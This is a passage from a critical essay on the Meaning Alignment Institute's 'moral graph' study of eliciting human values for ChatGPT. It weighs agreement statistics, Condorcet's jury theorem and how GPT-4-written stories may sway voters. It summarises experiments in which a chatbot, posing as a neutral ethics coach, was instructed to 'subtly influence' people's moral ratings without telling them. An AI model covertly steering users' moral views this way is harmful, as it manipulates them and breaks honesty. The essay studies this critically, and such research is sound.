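If the main text is right, the result shows that people accepted where their value had ended up. That is still useful evidence, but they may have accepted the position more easily because they saw another card below their own, and they may have deferred to the other voters. If the appendix is right, the result is much stronger evidence that participants recognised an improvement. To test whether people recognise one, the researchers could show them both cards without the votes and ask which is wiser.

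In the Christian participant's part of the graph, the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Many believers would find this wiser than "Religious Adherence", but she might not, because it could support a Buddhist's faith as easily as hers. The researchers don't report what she thought of it.

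### Legitimacy

The survey does support the more modest conclusion that participants saw the process as legitimate. People from both parties discussed divisive questions, felt they had conveyed their values, and mostly accepted the result. A developer that wants the public to trust its choices has good reason to care about this, whether or not the values are wise. The higher scores than Polis also support this conclusion, because it doesn't matter much here which part of the session people liked.

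Klingefjord and colleagues set a wider standard, that the people affected by a model should recognise and endorse the values behind it, but most of those people never took part. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask participants whether the right group had been consulted, and that they collected opinions only about the graph, not about how a model trained on it would behave.

The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. It could begin to measure the drop by showing participants the replies that their cards would produce. For the Christian participant, these would include ChatGPT's reply to a Muslim girl asking the same question.

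## What agreement and lived experience show

A short session may not make participants wiser, but the moral graph could still be wiser than any of them because it combines what 500 people said. Two arguments support this. The first relies on how much the participants agreed. If people who disagree about abortion separately judge the same value to be wiser, they are unlikely all to be wrong. The second is that a session doesn't have to produce reflection, because it can collect what people have already worked out over years.

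### How much people agreed

The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two of 71 possible arrows (just under 3%) as contested, and Klingefjord and colleagues write that they leave out a conflict about 4% of the time. The figures probably count slightly different things, but both are low for questions that the team picked because they divide people.

Klingefjord and colleagues think most conflicts over values are illusory. Someone who says abortion is murder has stated a position, and the value behind it may not clash with anyone else's. Other values seem to compete but actually suit different situations. When two values do conflict, both sides may still accept a further value that balances them. The Meaning Alignment Institute makes a similar point about the World Values Survey, which includes a question, put to people in many countries, about whether we rely too much on science and too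 little on faith. It doesn't cover what science or faith protects in people's lives, and the institute suspects that people would agree much more about that.

Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different values in their interviews, but the institute reports "many instances" in which they agreed that a third value was wiser. To find these, it searched the data for a Republican who had voted for value A and judged value C wiser than A, and a Democrat who had voted for value B and judged C wiser than B. One person from each party was therefore enough to make an instance. Suppose five Republicans who favour A read a story about moving from A to C, and five Democrats who favour B read one about moving from B to C. If each person has a 60% chance of approving, the chance that at least one on each side approves is about 98%. The search would nearly always find agreement, even with two in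 five people on each side rejecting C. The share of each party that approved would be much more informative.

The small number of contested arrows is better evidence of agreement across parties. If 13 of 15 voters approve an arrow, and at least five of the 15 belong to each party, the arrow has a majority in both. But the voters on a given arrow may not have been that mixed. The software gave participants the stories closest in theme to their own cards, so a story about moving from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" probably went mostly to religious people.

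### Where the agreement could come from

Abstract wording could explain some of the agreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but agree much more on the "slightly more abstract question" of what it should take into account. The bus driver and a woman who would send the girl to a counsellor at a clinic can both accept a card about finding wise mentors, because each pictures a different mentor, but ChatGPT still has to decide whom to suggest. Abstract wording can't explain all of the agreement, though, because participants also thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition, and plenty of sensible people would say the opposite.

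The process also removed much of the disagreement before anyone counted it. In its August 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it designed the interview to filter out the goals of groups, and that nobody should use the process for disputes in which one side has to lose. GPT-4 then proposed only pairs of values that it could connect by a plausible gain in wisdom. The two dropped arrows were those where voters disagreed about the direction, which excludes cases where half the voters see a gain in wisdom and the other half think the values are unrelated. Such an arrow should fail the separate test for widely spread answers, but the institute doesn't report how many did. A fair rate of agreement would cover every pair that people judged.

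Agreement may also depend on GPT-4 having written the cards, contexts and stories. In its plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute counted this as an advantage, because text written by a language model makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. In his talk, Klingefjord called a card's title and description "not super important" compared with the list of what a person attends to, but GPT-4 words that list too. When two people who would have argued in their own words agree on GPT-4's wording, GPT-4 may have found what they share or left out what divides them. It clearly left something out of the "Religious Adherence" card, which lacks the participant's condition about other faiths.

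GPT-4 also decides which value a story's narrator starts with and which one they grow into. A simple test would be to swap the two. In the reversed version of the story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator reads happily about astronomy for months, finishes nothing, and learns the worth of a routine. If readers called that a gain in wisdom too, their agreement with the original would reflect the storytelling more than the values. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post that announced the paper, asked more generally whether the team had data on how its results change when the process is varied in sensible ways. That seems the right question, and the paper reports only one version of the process.

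### Cards that suited every question

Klingefjord and colleagues also think the values carry over to new situations, because participants picked other people's cards as wise to apply about equally often whether the cards came from the participants' own scenario (38.2%) or another (38.3%).

A footnote in the paper makes the result much less surprising. The software began with the 12 cards that had the most votes per viewing and the 12 newest, ranked these by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. If the bus driver had written about mentors for the girl, he would tend to see cards about mentors or guidance from the homework question, and would rarely see cards that obviously didn't fit. The two percentages are therefore close partly because of how the software chose the cards. Five hundred people who see six cards each also make only 3,000 choices, and if half of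 those concerned cards from other scenarios, the study could easily miss a real difference of three or four percentage points.

Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't approving everything. But we don't know whether they judged the cards on their merits. Approval rates for each card would help. If some cards won 70% approval in every scenario and others 10%, participants were judging the cards, and the popular ones are general. If nearly every card came out around 38%, participants may have been picking two or three of the six without much thought. The researchers could also include a card that shouldn't fit, such as one about reporting historical facts precisely, and see how many people apply it to the girl.

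Even on the favourable reading, the result fits the theory a little awkwardly. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging partly because values are highly contextual, and a card that suits abortion and homework equally well doesn't look very contextual. They can reply that the same context can occur in different scenarios. A girl considering an abortion and an exhausted parent may both be in distress, so a card for advising people in distress could belong to one context and still suit both questions. That is a good reply, but percentages for whole scenarios can't confirm it.

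### Condorcet's theorem

Even if the agreement is real, we still need a reason to think that what people agree on is wise. The best-known result in favour of majorities is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. A group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right tells us nothing about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

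For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Fifteen is a useful size because the average arrow in the moral graph has at most about 15 votes.

| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 15 right | Majority of 101 right |
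|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 45% | 35% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% | 84% |
| 60% | 79% | 98% |

Klingefjord and colleagues attribute their hope that more participants will yield wiser values to PageRank and deliberative democracy, not to this theorem. But the theorem is the clearest mathematical reason to expect this, since it shows how people who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin flip could be very reliable as a group. The upper half of the table is just as important, because it shows that if people are slightly less accurate than a coin flip on some question, adding more of them makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

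### What being right would mean

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. Whether a defendant committed a crime doesn't depend on what the jurors say, so the assumption is easy to accept for a jury. It is harder to accept for a vote on whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, especially since the paper defines "wiser" by what a person considers wiser.

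If the correct answer is defined as whatever most Americans would say, the theorem applies, but trivially. If 60% of the population would approve an arrow, a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority, and most of a random group of 15 will usually agree with it too. This is ordinary polling, and it doesn't make the majority's opinion any wiser.

The paper's definition offers a better candidate, since it says that a person who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the old one. Whether this usually happens to people who move from discipline to curiosity is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on the vote. But then we need a reason to believe that voters are right about it more than half the time. They may do well on questions close to ordinary life, such as whether it helps to be listened to before being advised, but badly where an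 attractive idea is widely shared and false. If most voters assume that whatever is more enjoyable also works better, their chance of being right about the homework story could be well under 50%.

People who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes can say that a vote is correct if it matches those facts. The theorem is compatible with this view, but it can't show that voters judge those facts competently. The moral graph project has no outside check on any of its arrows, so nobody knows which row of the table applies.

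### Fifteen readers of one story

The participants took part online and never met. This is a real advantage over a meeting, because no confident speaker could sway the others. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who can't influence one another may still not be independent in the sense the theorem requires. Voters who share evidence, or the concepts they use to interpret it, tend to be right or wrong together.

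Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, treat each vote as a signal about the evidence, and the evidence as a signal about the truth. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings of the evidence but doesn't correct for evidence that points the wrong way. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, a thousand sensible jurors who all see that hair will make the same mistake as twelve. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

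This fits the moral graph closely, because everyone who votes on a story reads the same few sentences. Suppose a story has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, and each reader has an 80% chance of taking it the way an ideal reader would. A single reader is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A majority of 15 independent voters this accurate would be right about 83% of the time. With 15 readers of one story, the majority is right about 70% of the time, and a million readers wouldn't improve on that. The numbers are invented, but accuracy has a ceiling whatever numbers one chooses. A very clear but misleading story would also produce the near-unanimity seen in the graph.

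Looking at one story at a time doesn't make the theorem apply. The story's readers may well be independent, but if the story misleads, each of them is more likely wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence, and Dietrich (2008) argues that no notion of probability justifies both premises at once. According to the encyclopedia, a more modest conclusion is still within reach: larger groups can be more reliable than smaller ones, as long as people are competent more often than not across the questions they face. For the moral graph, this means that more voters could improve the arrows on average, but we still wouldn't know which arrows are bad.

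For agreement to show more, the researchers would have to vary the evidence as well as the voters. For example, 15 people could each read an account of the same change by a different writer. Klingefjord and colleagues propose something close to this, replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

At least one real story is already available, the Christian participant's account of how she matured in her faith after her pregnancy scare and stopped being pro-choice. A mixed group of Americans would probably disagree about whether she became wiser. If people disagreed about real stories but agreed about GPT-4's, the agreement in the graph would depend heavily on who wrote the stories.

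### Reflection done before the session

Her interview also supports the second argument. She had thought about abortion before, so she wasn't relying only on the interview's fifteen minutes. Similarly, a nurse can explain in two minutes a lesson that took her twenty years to learn. If sessions collect such lessons from many people, and the graph brings the best ones to the top, then the length of a session doesn't show how much thought went into the result.

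In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute said it hoped that participants would recognise the values of people with relevant experience as wiser than their own. Its examples were a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner and a counsellor, rabbi or pastor who has often consoled distressed children. *11 Principles for Wise AI*, a draft for comment marked as not yet a public statement, goes further and predicts that people with unique life experiences "will have the wisest values for those contexts".

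Klingefjord and colleagues tested the idea on the abortion question. They used a language model to search the transcripts for participants who explicitly mentioned having or considering an abortion, and found 60 such conversations containing 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations (about 13 people). The researchers treated it as the expert value and tracked its rank as they added more participants' votes. It rose to the top under PageRank, which gives credit for chains of arrows, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

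The body of the paper describes this as "some evidence", which is about right. The abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but one value in one scenario isn't enough to support that.

The case is also weaker than it first looks. About 47 of the 60 people with relevant experience expressed one of the other 19 values, and the paper doesn't examine how their values fared in the ranking. It also doesn't compare how often people with and without that experience expressed "Informed Autonomy", although this would be easy to do from the transcripts. The title resembles informed consent, a standard idea in medicine, and many people who have never faced an unwanted pregnancy might have proposed it. If they did so just as often, its rise shows only that a popular value did well.

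It is also unclear what the difference between the two methods of counting shows. If we already know that "Informed Autonomy" is the wisest value, the difference favours PageRank, which identified it when direct voting didn't. But the main reason for calling the value wise is that experienced people held it. Someone who doubts that this makes it wise can instead conclude, from the same two lines on the graph, that the formula moved the value up even though participants didn't especially favour it.

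### Whether people thought about it, and whether they can say what they thought

The argument from prior reflection assumes several things, most basically that participants had reflected. Going through an experience doesn't guarantee that. The search would have counted a woman who considered an abortion for one frightened afternoon and never thought of it again. The argument is also much stronger for some questions than for others. Many participants will have experience of parent-child relationships, but few besides reporters and police officers can have any experience relevant to the question about the rioters' weapons.

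People must also be able to report what they learned, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether they can. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and instead give a reason that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

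Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many of these experiments hid the true cause from participants by design, so it was unsurprising that they missed it. They thought it was more useful to ask when people can report on their thinking. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon answered that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to at the time, but are much less accurate when they explain afterwards why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson had already accepted that people know what they are currently attending to.

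This helps the moral graph more than one might expect. The interviewer asks what people pay attention to when they choose, which is closer to what Ericsson and Simon thought people could report than asking for reasons would be. Klingefjord and colleagues add that someone who hasn't lived by a value won't know what attending to it is like, which should make a card hard to fake. But nobody is making the choice during the session. The Christian participant was recalling a scare from her college years after changing her mind about abortion, so her present views could easily have affected her memory. The Meaning Alignment Institute worried about a related problem it called introspection bias, which is that the interview may favour people who are good at describing their inner lives. A kind but inarticulate person could have much to teach ChatGPT and still end up with a weak card.

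*AI and My Values* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well a language model can infer values from conversation. A model inferred people's ratings of 19 basic values from their casual chats, and the researchers compared these with the ratings people gave in a survey. On a six-point scale, the two matched exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random ratings would match exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point about 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by a great deal. Some participants thought it had handled ambiguous questions better than the survey did. It did worse on values that had never come up in the chats. An interview designed to bring out values should do better than casual chat, but it has the same weakness on values the participant doesn't mention.

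### From experience to advice

Even if people did reflect and can report the results, it doesn't follow that experience made them wiser. Experience does often give people knowledge that others lack. A woman who has been through an abortion may know which remarks were kind, how long she waited for an appointment, and what she wished someone had told her. Anyone designing a chatbot's answer to the girl should ask such people.

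But people with some experience of the decision draw different lessons from it, and 60 of them expressed 20 different values. The Christian participant, who said she would have had an abortion, is presumably one of the 60, and she ended with "Religious Adherence". If experience made her wise about this question, it still led her to a different value from the 13 people who expressed "Informed Autonomy". Each of them also knows only one side of the choice at first hand, and may have reasons to make peace with it.

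The institute's own examples, the pastor and the doctor, are better in this respect. They have advised many people and seen how some of them fared, so they have had chances to find out if their advice was bad. A person who made the decision once has had only one such chance. But the test looked for people who had faced an abortion themselves, not people who had helped others through one.

Finally, the experience has to carry over to a chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants say which values they would use themselves, whereas a language model will act on them, and that the best values for the two may differ, for example in therapy. When the bus driver advised his niece, he knew her and the older relative he sent her to, and he could ring a week later to see how she was, whereas ChatGPT has only one sentence from a stranger. It may also give similar advice to thousands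 of girls, so a preference for, say, trusted elders would act more like a public policy than one man's suggestion. The researchers note that a conversational system can be talking to hundreds of millions of people and that a human in that position "would have some moral learning to do", but no participant has that experience to draw on.

A better test would cover all three scenarios and define in advance who counts as experienced. Researchers could use a questionnaire before the interview to ask about people's experience, including experience of giving advice. They could then track every value that experienced people hold and compare its rise with that of values equally popular among everyone else. If the values of experienced people consistently did better, the argument from prior reflection would have real support, though the same voters reading GPT-4's stories would still be deciding what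 counts as better.

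## How far the language model shapes the answers

In the moral graph project, GPT-4 wrote nearly everything that people read and judged, apart from the participants' own chat messages. Whether this undermines the results depends on whether and how people's values changed as they read it.

### Articulating, constructing and persuading

The bus driver first answered that ChatGPT should send the girl to her pastor. An interview might help him articulate a value that already guides his choices. He may always have sent worried people to someone older who has been through something similar, but never put this into words until the chatbot asked what the rule about pastors was meant to protect.

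The interview might instead help him construct a value. Some psychologists think people often form preferences only when someone asks for them, and he may never have considered what a chatbot should attend to. He remembers his niece because the chatbot asks for a personal story, and he builds an answer around her. The chatbot also sometimes asks about someone the user admires. If it had asked him that, he might have thought of an old colleague who never abandoned a friend, and ended up just as sincerely with a card about loyalty.

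Finally, the chatbot or a story might persuade him, by giving him an attractive reason to adopt a value he didn't hold before.

The argument that participants bring years of reflection to the session works only for articulation, where they put into words values they already hold. In construction, where they form values during the session, they can still reach a considered judgment if they think carefully, although the result depends partly on the questions. Persuasion can also improve their opinions, since people learn from good arguments, but the quality of the result depends on whoever supplies the arguments.

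In principle, researchers could tell articulation, construction and persuasion apart. An articulated value should come out much the same with a different interviewer and fit choices the person made earlier. A constructed value should vary with the order and wording of the questions, while persuasion should move people in whatever direction the text favours. Each participant in the trial had only one interview, so the results can't separate the three.

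### Where the model comes in

| Step | What a model writes or selects | What could happen to the participant's value |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Questions, and a summary of each answer | Articulation or construction; persuasion if the summaries lead |
| Values card | The title, the summary and the list of things to attend to | Articulation if the card is accurate; construction if it sharpens a vague view |
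| Merging | A verdict that somebody else's card expresses the same value | Articulation if the match is good; otherwise persuasion to accept a stranger's wording |
| Other people's cards | Six cards similar to the participant's own | Construction or mild persuasion, through what people see |
| Context | A phrase such as "When advising someone in distress" | Construction, because the phrase suggests what the question is about |
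| Pairing | Two values, and which of them the narrator outgrows | Persuasion, because voters see only one direction |
| Story | The narrator's experience and the lesson | Persuasion |
| Choice of stories | Three stories close in theme to the participant's card | Persuasion, through who reads which story |

The researchers also used language models in the analysis to rate how ideological participants' first messages were and to find conversations that mentioned abortion. This can't have influenced the participants, but it can affect the researchers' conclusions about them.

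The interview is probably the least worrying step because most of its questions concern the participant's own life. But the chatbot sums up each answer before asking the next question, and people can pick up its language, as the Christian participant did when she twice answered in the chatbot's phrases. The model has more freedom with the card. Klingefjord and colleagues see it as an advantage that they can tune how specific the cards are, so a setting the researchers choose partly determines what people appear to value.

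When the software finds a match and merges the two cards, the participant sees only the older one and can't compare it with the card the model wrote from their own interview.

The stories leave the most room for persuasion. The researchers designed the prompts to make changes in values "seem like plausible gains in wisdom". This is a reasonable way to explain a proposed arrow to voters, but it is also how one would instruct a model to argue for the arrow. The researchers call susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback of their method and say more work is needed to learn how much a convincing story can sway people in either direction.

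### Three experiments on short exchanges

Three experiments measured how brief exchanges with a chatbot affect people's moral views. Teng, Zhong and colleagues instructed a chatbot to change people's ratings of everyday wrongs without their knowledge (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 2026). Lyu, Kim and colleagues had people discuss moral dilemmas with a model that reasoned from a single moral theory (*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 2026). Rahman, Sadek and Desai forbade the model to advocate any values (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026).

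In the table, a standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how much people's scores ordinarily differ from one another.

| | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 young adults in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up | 124 in the first study, 274 Americans in the second | 200 US adults |
| Exchange | Five minutes on each of four scenarios | On average, two or three exchanges on each of 20 dilemmas | One chat of up to ten minutes |
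| Comparison | The same people chatting about neutral topics | First study: a model with the rival theory; second study: also a group with no model | A fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma |
| Instruction to the model | Raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, without saying so | Follow rule-based or outcome-based morality | Support reasoning without advocating values or recommending an action |
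| Immediate change | Low ratings rose by 1.25 points and high ones fell by 0.5 on a nine-point scale | Towards the model's theory; the two groups differed by 0.90 and 0.98 SD on the two leanings | Towards personal interests over social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 SD |
| Persistence | Still present after two weeks | Still present after two weeks, at 0.53 and 0.73 SD | Gone by the next task |

Participants in Hong Kong read about situations such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. They rated how immoral the act was, discussed it with the chatbot, and rated it again. The prompt described the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" who should "subtly influence" the rating. Its instructions were to ask for the participant's reasons, then bring up foreseeable harm to raise a low rating, or motives and pressure to lower a high one.

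People liked this chatbot about as much as the one that chatted about cats and dogs, and found it about as convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, which is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. The similar ratings also weaken the reassurance that Klingefjord and colleagues draw from strongly ideological participants, who might have suspected an attempt to convert them but felt well represented. If people can like a chatbot that steers them as much as one that doesn't, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they weren't steered.

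The size of the effect is harder to judge. The control chats were about other topics, so five minutes of thinking about the manager might have changed some ratings without any steering. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at similarly high and low ratings in the control condition. These hadn't moved significantly straight after the chats, but by the follow-up the high ones had fallen too. The chatbot's lasting effect is therefore probably smaller than the raw change in ratings. The largest effect at follow-up is 2.07 SD in the abstract and 2.27 SD in the main text. Either would be surprisingly large for a five-minute conversation, and the analysis included only 26 people.

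Lyu and colleagues offer better evidence, because they randomly assigned which way the model argued. In their first study, people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that argued either for following rules or for weighing outcomes, then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged them all alone again. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, and in the other half it would bring less. Comparing each person's answers across the two halves gives separate scores for following rules and for weighing outcomes. Each version strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged.

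The second study added people who judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with them, the group with the rule-based model scored 0.77 SD higher on following rules, and the group with the outcome-based model scored 0.67 SD higher on weighing outcomes. Participants then gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed. By strengthening people's attachment to rules, the rule-based model lowered their support for nearly all the proposals. This shift toward rules reduced agreement with full freedom of choice on abortion by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based model had no comparable effect.

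### The model that was told not to advocate

The third experiment is the closest to value elicitation. Rahman and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, as the moral graph project did, and asked them to advise a stranger facing a real dilemma. One dilemma, taken from the forum site Reddit, was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner preferred to stay. After writing their advice, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. They did this three times, with a new dilemma each time. A model took part only in the second round, when three quarters of the participants chatted with it and the rest read a fixed text.

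People who chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. This was mainly because they rated self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, more highly, while their raw ratings of concern for others barely fell. Models from three different companies moved people in much the same direction. How favourably someone rated the model did not predict how far their values had moved.

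A shift of 0.37 to 0.51 SD is moderate, but it could matter in a vote. If opinion followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise support from 50% to about 64–69%. Under the moral graph's majority rule, that would be enough to create an arrow.

The model's words may not have caused the shift. The chats required at least five messages or the full ten minutes, and people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on that round than those who read the text. The extra time to think could have contributed. But participants' advice resembled what their own chatbot had told them more than it resembled another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. They rarely copied whole phrases, and their advice didn't become noticeably more alike.

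Rahman and colleagues say that a values profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect "priorities made salient by the elicitation setting itself". They suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, eliciting them in some independent way, or asking again later.

The change may have disappeared partly because this experiment moved to a new dilemma and asked about general priorities, whereas the other two returned to the same cases after two weeks. A participant could still have held a changed view of the job offer without it affecting how they rated their values after reading the new dilemma.

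### How far the findings carry over

The moral graph's interviewer is more like the thinking partner in the third experiment than like a persuader. It may well influence people less than the thinking partner did, because it asks for the participant's own considerations, whereas the thinking partner started every conversation by setting out the main ones. The newer models may also be more or less persuasive than the GPT-4 of 2023.

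There is little evidence linking the shift towards personal interests to the success of "Informed Autonomy" on the abortion question. Rahman and colleagues found the shift mainly in achievement and power, which belong to a different group of values from autonomy.

The stories are more like the first two experiments, since the prompts favour one side. But a story is a single paragraph that can't answer objections. Its readers also judge a fictional narrator, so the bus driver could agree that the narrator grew wiser without changing any of his own values. This reduces the risk to him more than the risk to the graph, because the graph records only his verdict on the narrator, and a story can affect it just by swaying that verdict.

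The fixed text in the third experiment doesn't settle the matter either. People who read it shifted much less than people who chatted, but the text only restated considerations already in the dilemma and didn't describe someone who had abandoned one value for a better one.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a session of this length can change what people say they value, even when nobody intends it to. We can't tell from them how much this happened in 2023.

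### Learning and influence look alike

A project that promises wiser values should want some participants to change their minds. Klingefjord and colleagues report that people left with a better idea of what mattered to them than they had going in. But people may say this whether they learned something or the chatbot talked them into a new view.

The prompt for the Hong Kong chatbot shows how hard it can be to tell hidden steering from honest interviewing. Its stated main aim was to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective", and it included advice to take small steps, ask open questions and respect the other person's reasons. This is also good advice for an honest interviewer. Someone who read only one conversation might admire the coaching, because the hidden direction becomes clear only from the instructions or from comparing many conversations.

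Asking whether the change lasts doesn't help much either. Lyu and colleagues interpret the effects after two weeks as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but chance determined which arguments each person heard. Two similar people could leave with lasting but opposite leanings, each supported by reasons they now accepted. Each may have learned something true about rules or outcomes, but their overall verdicts would depend on which model they happened to use.

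A better test is whether an equally good conversation in the other direction would have worked just as well. If so, the change reflects the conversation more than the values. In the moral graph, a yes vote is strong evidence only if convincing moral reasoning is hard to fake, meaning that GPT-4 could not take any two values and write an equally persuasive story of growth in either direction.

The researchers hope that people could check a superintelligent AI's additions to the graph. This hope depends on the same thing, because a more capable system would presumably also write more convincing stories for bad arrows.

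### Reversing the stories

The missing control is a set of equally well-written stories in which people make the opposite move. The astronomy reader from the last section who learns the worth of a routine would narrate one of them.

For a fair comparison, the language model should write both versions from the same prompts, at the same length and with the same steps. Readers who don't know the study's purpose could rate how vivid and clear each story is, and the researchers could drop pairs in which one story is plainly better written. They would then assign each participant to one version at random. Random assignment matters because people in the original trial received stories close to their own cards, so differences between readers could be mistaken for differences between stories. A third group would see only the two cards and the context, and choose the wiser value.

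The percentages below are invented to show what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Original story: "became wiser" | Reversed story: "became wiser" | Cards alone: choose the graph's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters recognise the wiser value | 85% | 20% | 80% |
| Both the value and the story matter | 85% | 50% | 65% |
| The story decides | 85% | 85% | 50% |

The original trial collected data for only the first column, which is the same under all three hypotheses. The gap between the first two columns measures how much the direction of the change matters to voters. It is 65 points in the top row, 35 in the middle row and zero in the bottom row.

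Voters could reasonably give 85% approval both to a story about moving from discipline to curiosity and to one about the reverse. An exhausted student may need curiosity and a drifting one may need routine, so both narrators could have learned something. The arrow from discipline to curiosity would still be unjustified as a ranking, since it would exist only because GPT-4 had written that story and not the other. A large gap in approval would show that the stories didn't decide the vote, but not that the preferred value is wiser. Voters might find curiosity more appealing than discipline, whichever story they read.

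The test would not need a much larger trial. Splitting the same 1,500 possible judgments evenly between original and reversed stories would let us measure the average gap to within about five percentage points, if we treat the judgments as independent. Testing a particular arrow would take more votes, since even 100 for each version would leave a margin of error of about 14 points.

The closest existing evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to models arguing from rival theories and found that both models moved people toward the theory they argued from. The two theories conflict in only half of the study's dilemmas, and where they conflict, either side should be easy to argue. But the moral graph's questions are contentious too, so it would be surprising if the reversed stories won hardly any support.

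### Human influence

Defenders of the project can reply that people influence each other too. A human interviewer nods at some answers and not others, and whoever writes the briefing papers for a deliberative poll decides which facts come first. Even a survey question can favour one answer. If any influence disqualified a method, nobody could learn what the public thinks.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral session, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a control. Organisers of deliberative polls use mixed advisory committees and competing experts to guard against misleading briefings, whereas voters on the moral graph read a single writer's story, which goes in only one direction.

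GPT-4 conducts every interview and writes every story, so any consistent leaning in the model affects the whole graph. With fifty human interviewers, some personal leanings might cancel out, although interviewers from the same background could share a bias. Using several models might not solve this, because the three in the advice experiment moved people in much the same direction.

It is still unclear whether a chatbot influences people more than a human would, and none of the three experiments included a human interviewer for comparison. Teng and colleagues note that when people adjust their judgments to match others', the effect typically fades within about three days, and they suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer. But going along with other people's opinions is quite different from discussing a case for five minutes. Lyu and colleagues give reasons why a chatbot could have either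 more or less influence than a human. People may be less defensive with a machine that seems to have no agenda, or they may distrust its moral advice because it has no feelings.

The moral graph project could still use the deliberative poll's remedy. GPT-4 could write two stories for each voter, one in which curiosity replaces discipline and one in which discipline replaces curiosity. Voters would then at least know that there is a case for each side.

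## What more time does to moral judgments

The chatbot's influence would be less worrying if participants gave the same answers after thinking for longer. No published study seems to have checked this for the moral graph, but researchers have given people extra time on many other questions, including ones about vaccine prices and incest. The answers changed a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. Where they did change, we need a further argument to show that they improved.

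### Values people build when asked

In his 1991 paper *Value elicitation: is there anything in there?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two opposing views of how people answer questions about their values. On one view, people already know what they want on almost any subject, and the interviewer only has to ask clearly. On the other, they hold a few basic values and have to work out, often on the spot, what these imply for each new question. Fischhoff thought the truth usually lies between the two and depends on the topic. People are more likely to have an answer ready if they are familiar with the topic, are personally affected by it, and have heard others discuss it.

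The bus driver meets these conditions when deciding how to help a frightened niece, but not when deciding what a chatbot should pay attention to when a stranger writes to it, because he has probably never thought about that before.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct preferences when asked about them. The best-known evidence is preference reversals. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize. But when asked what they would sell each bet for, many of the same people put a higher price on the second. Both questions are supposed to reveal which bet they value more, so someone with a fixed preference should rank the bets the same way each time.

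How an interviewer describes a question matters, but people's judgments don't shift with every passing cue. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that researchers once grouped together two kinds of finding that both seemed to show that human judgment is radically unstable. In priming experiments, a barely noticeable cue supposedly changes what people think or do. In framing experiments, the description of the choice changes. As the title suggests, only the framing effects have held up.

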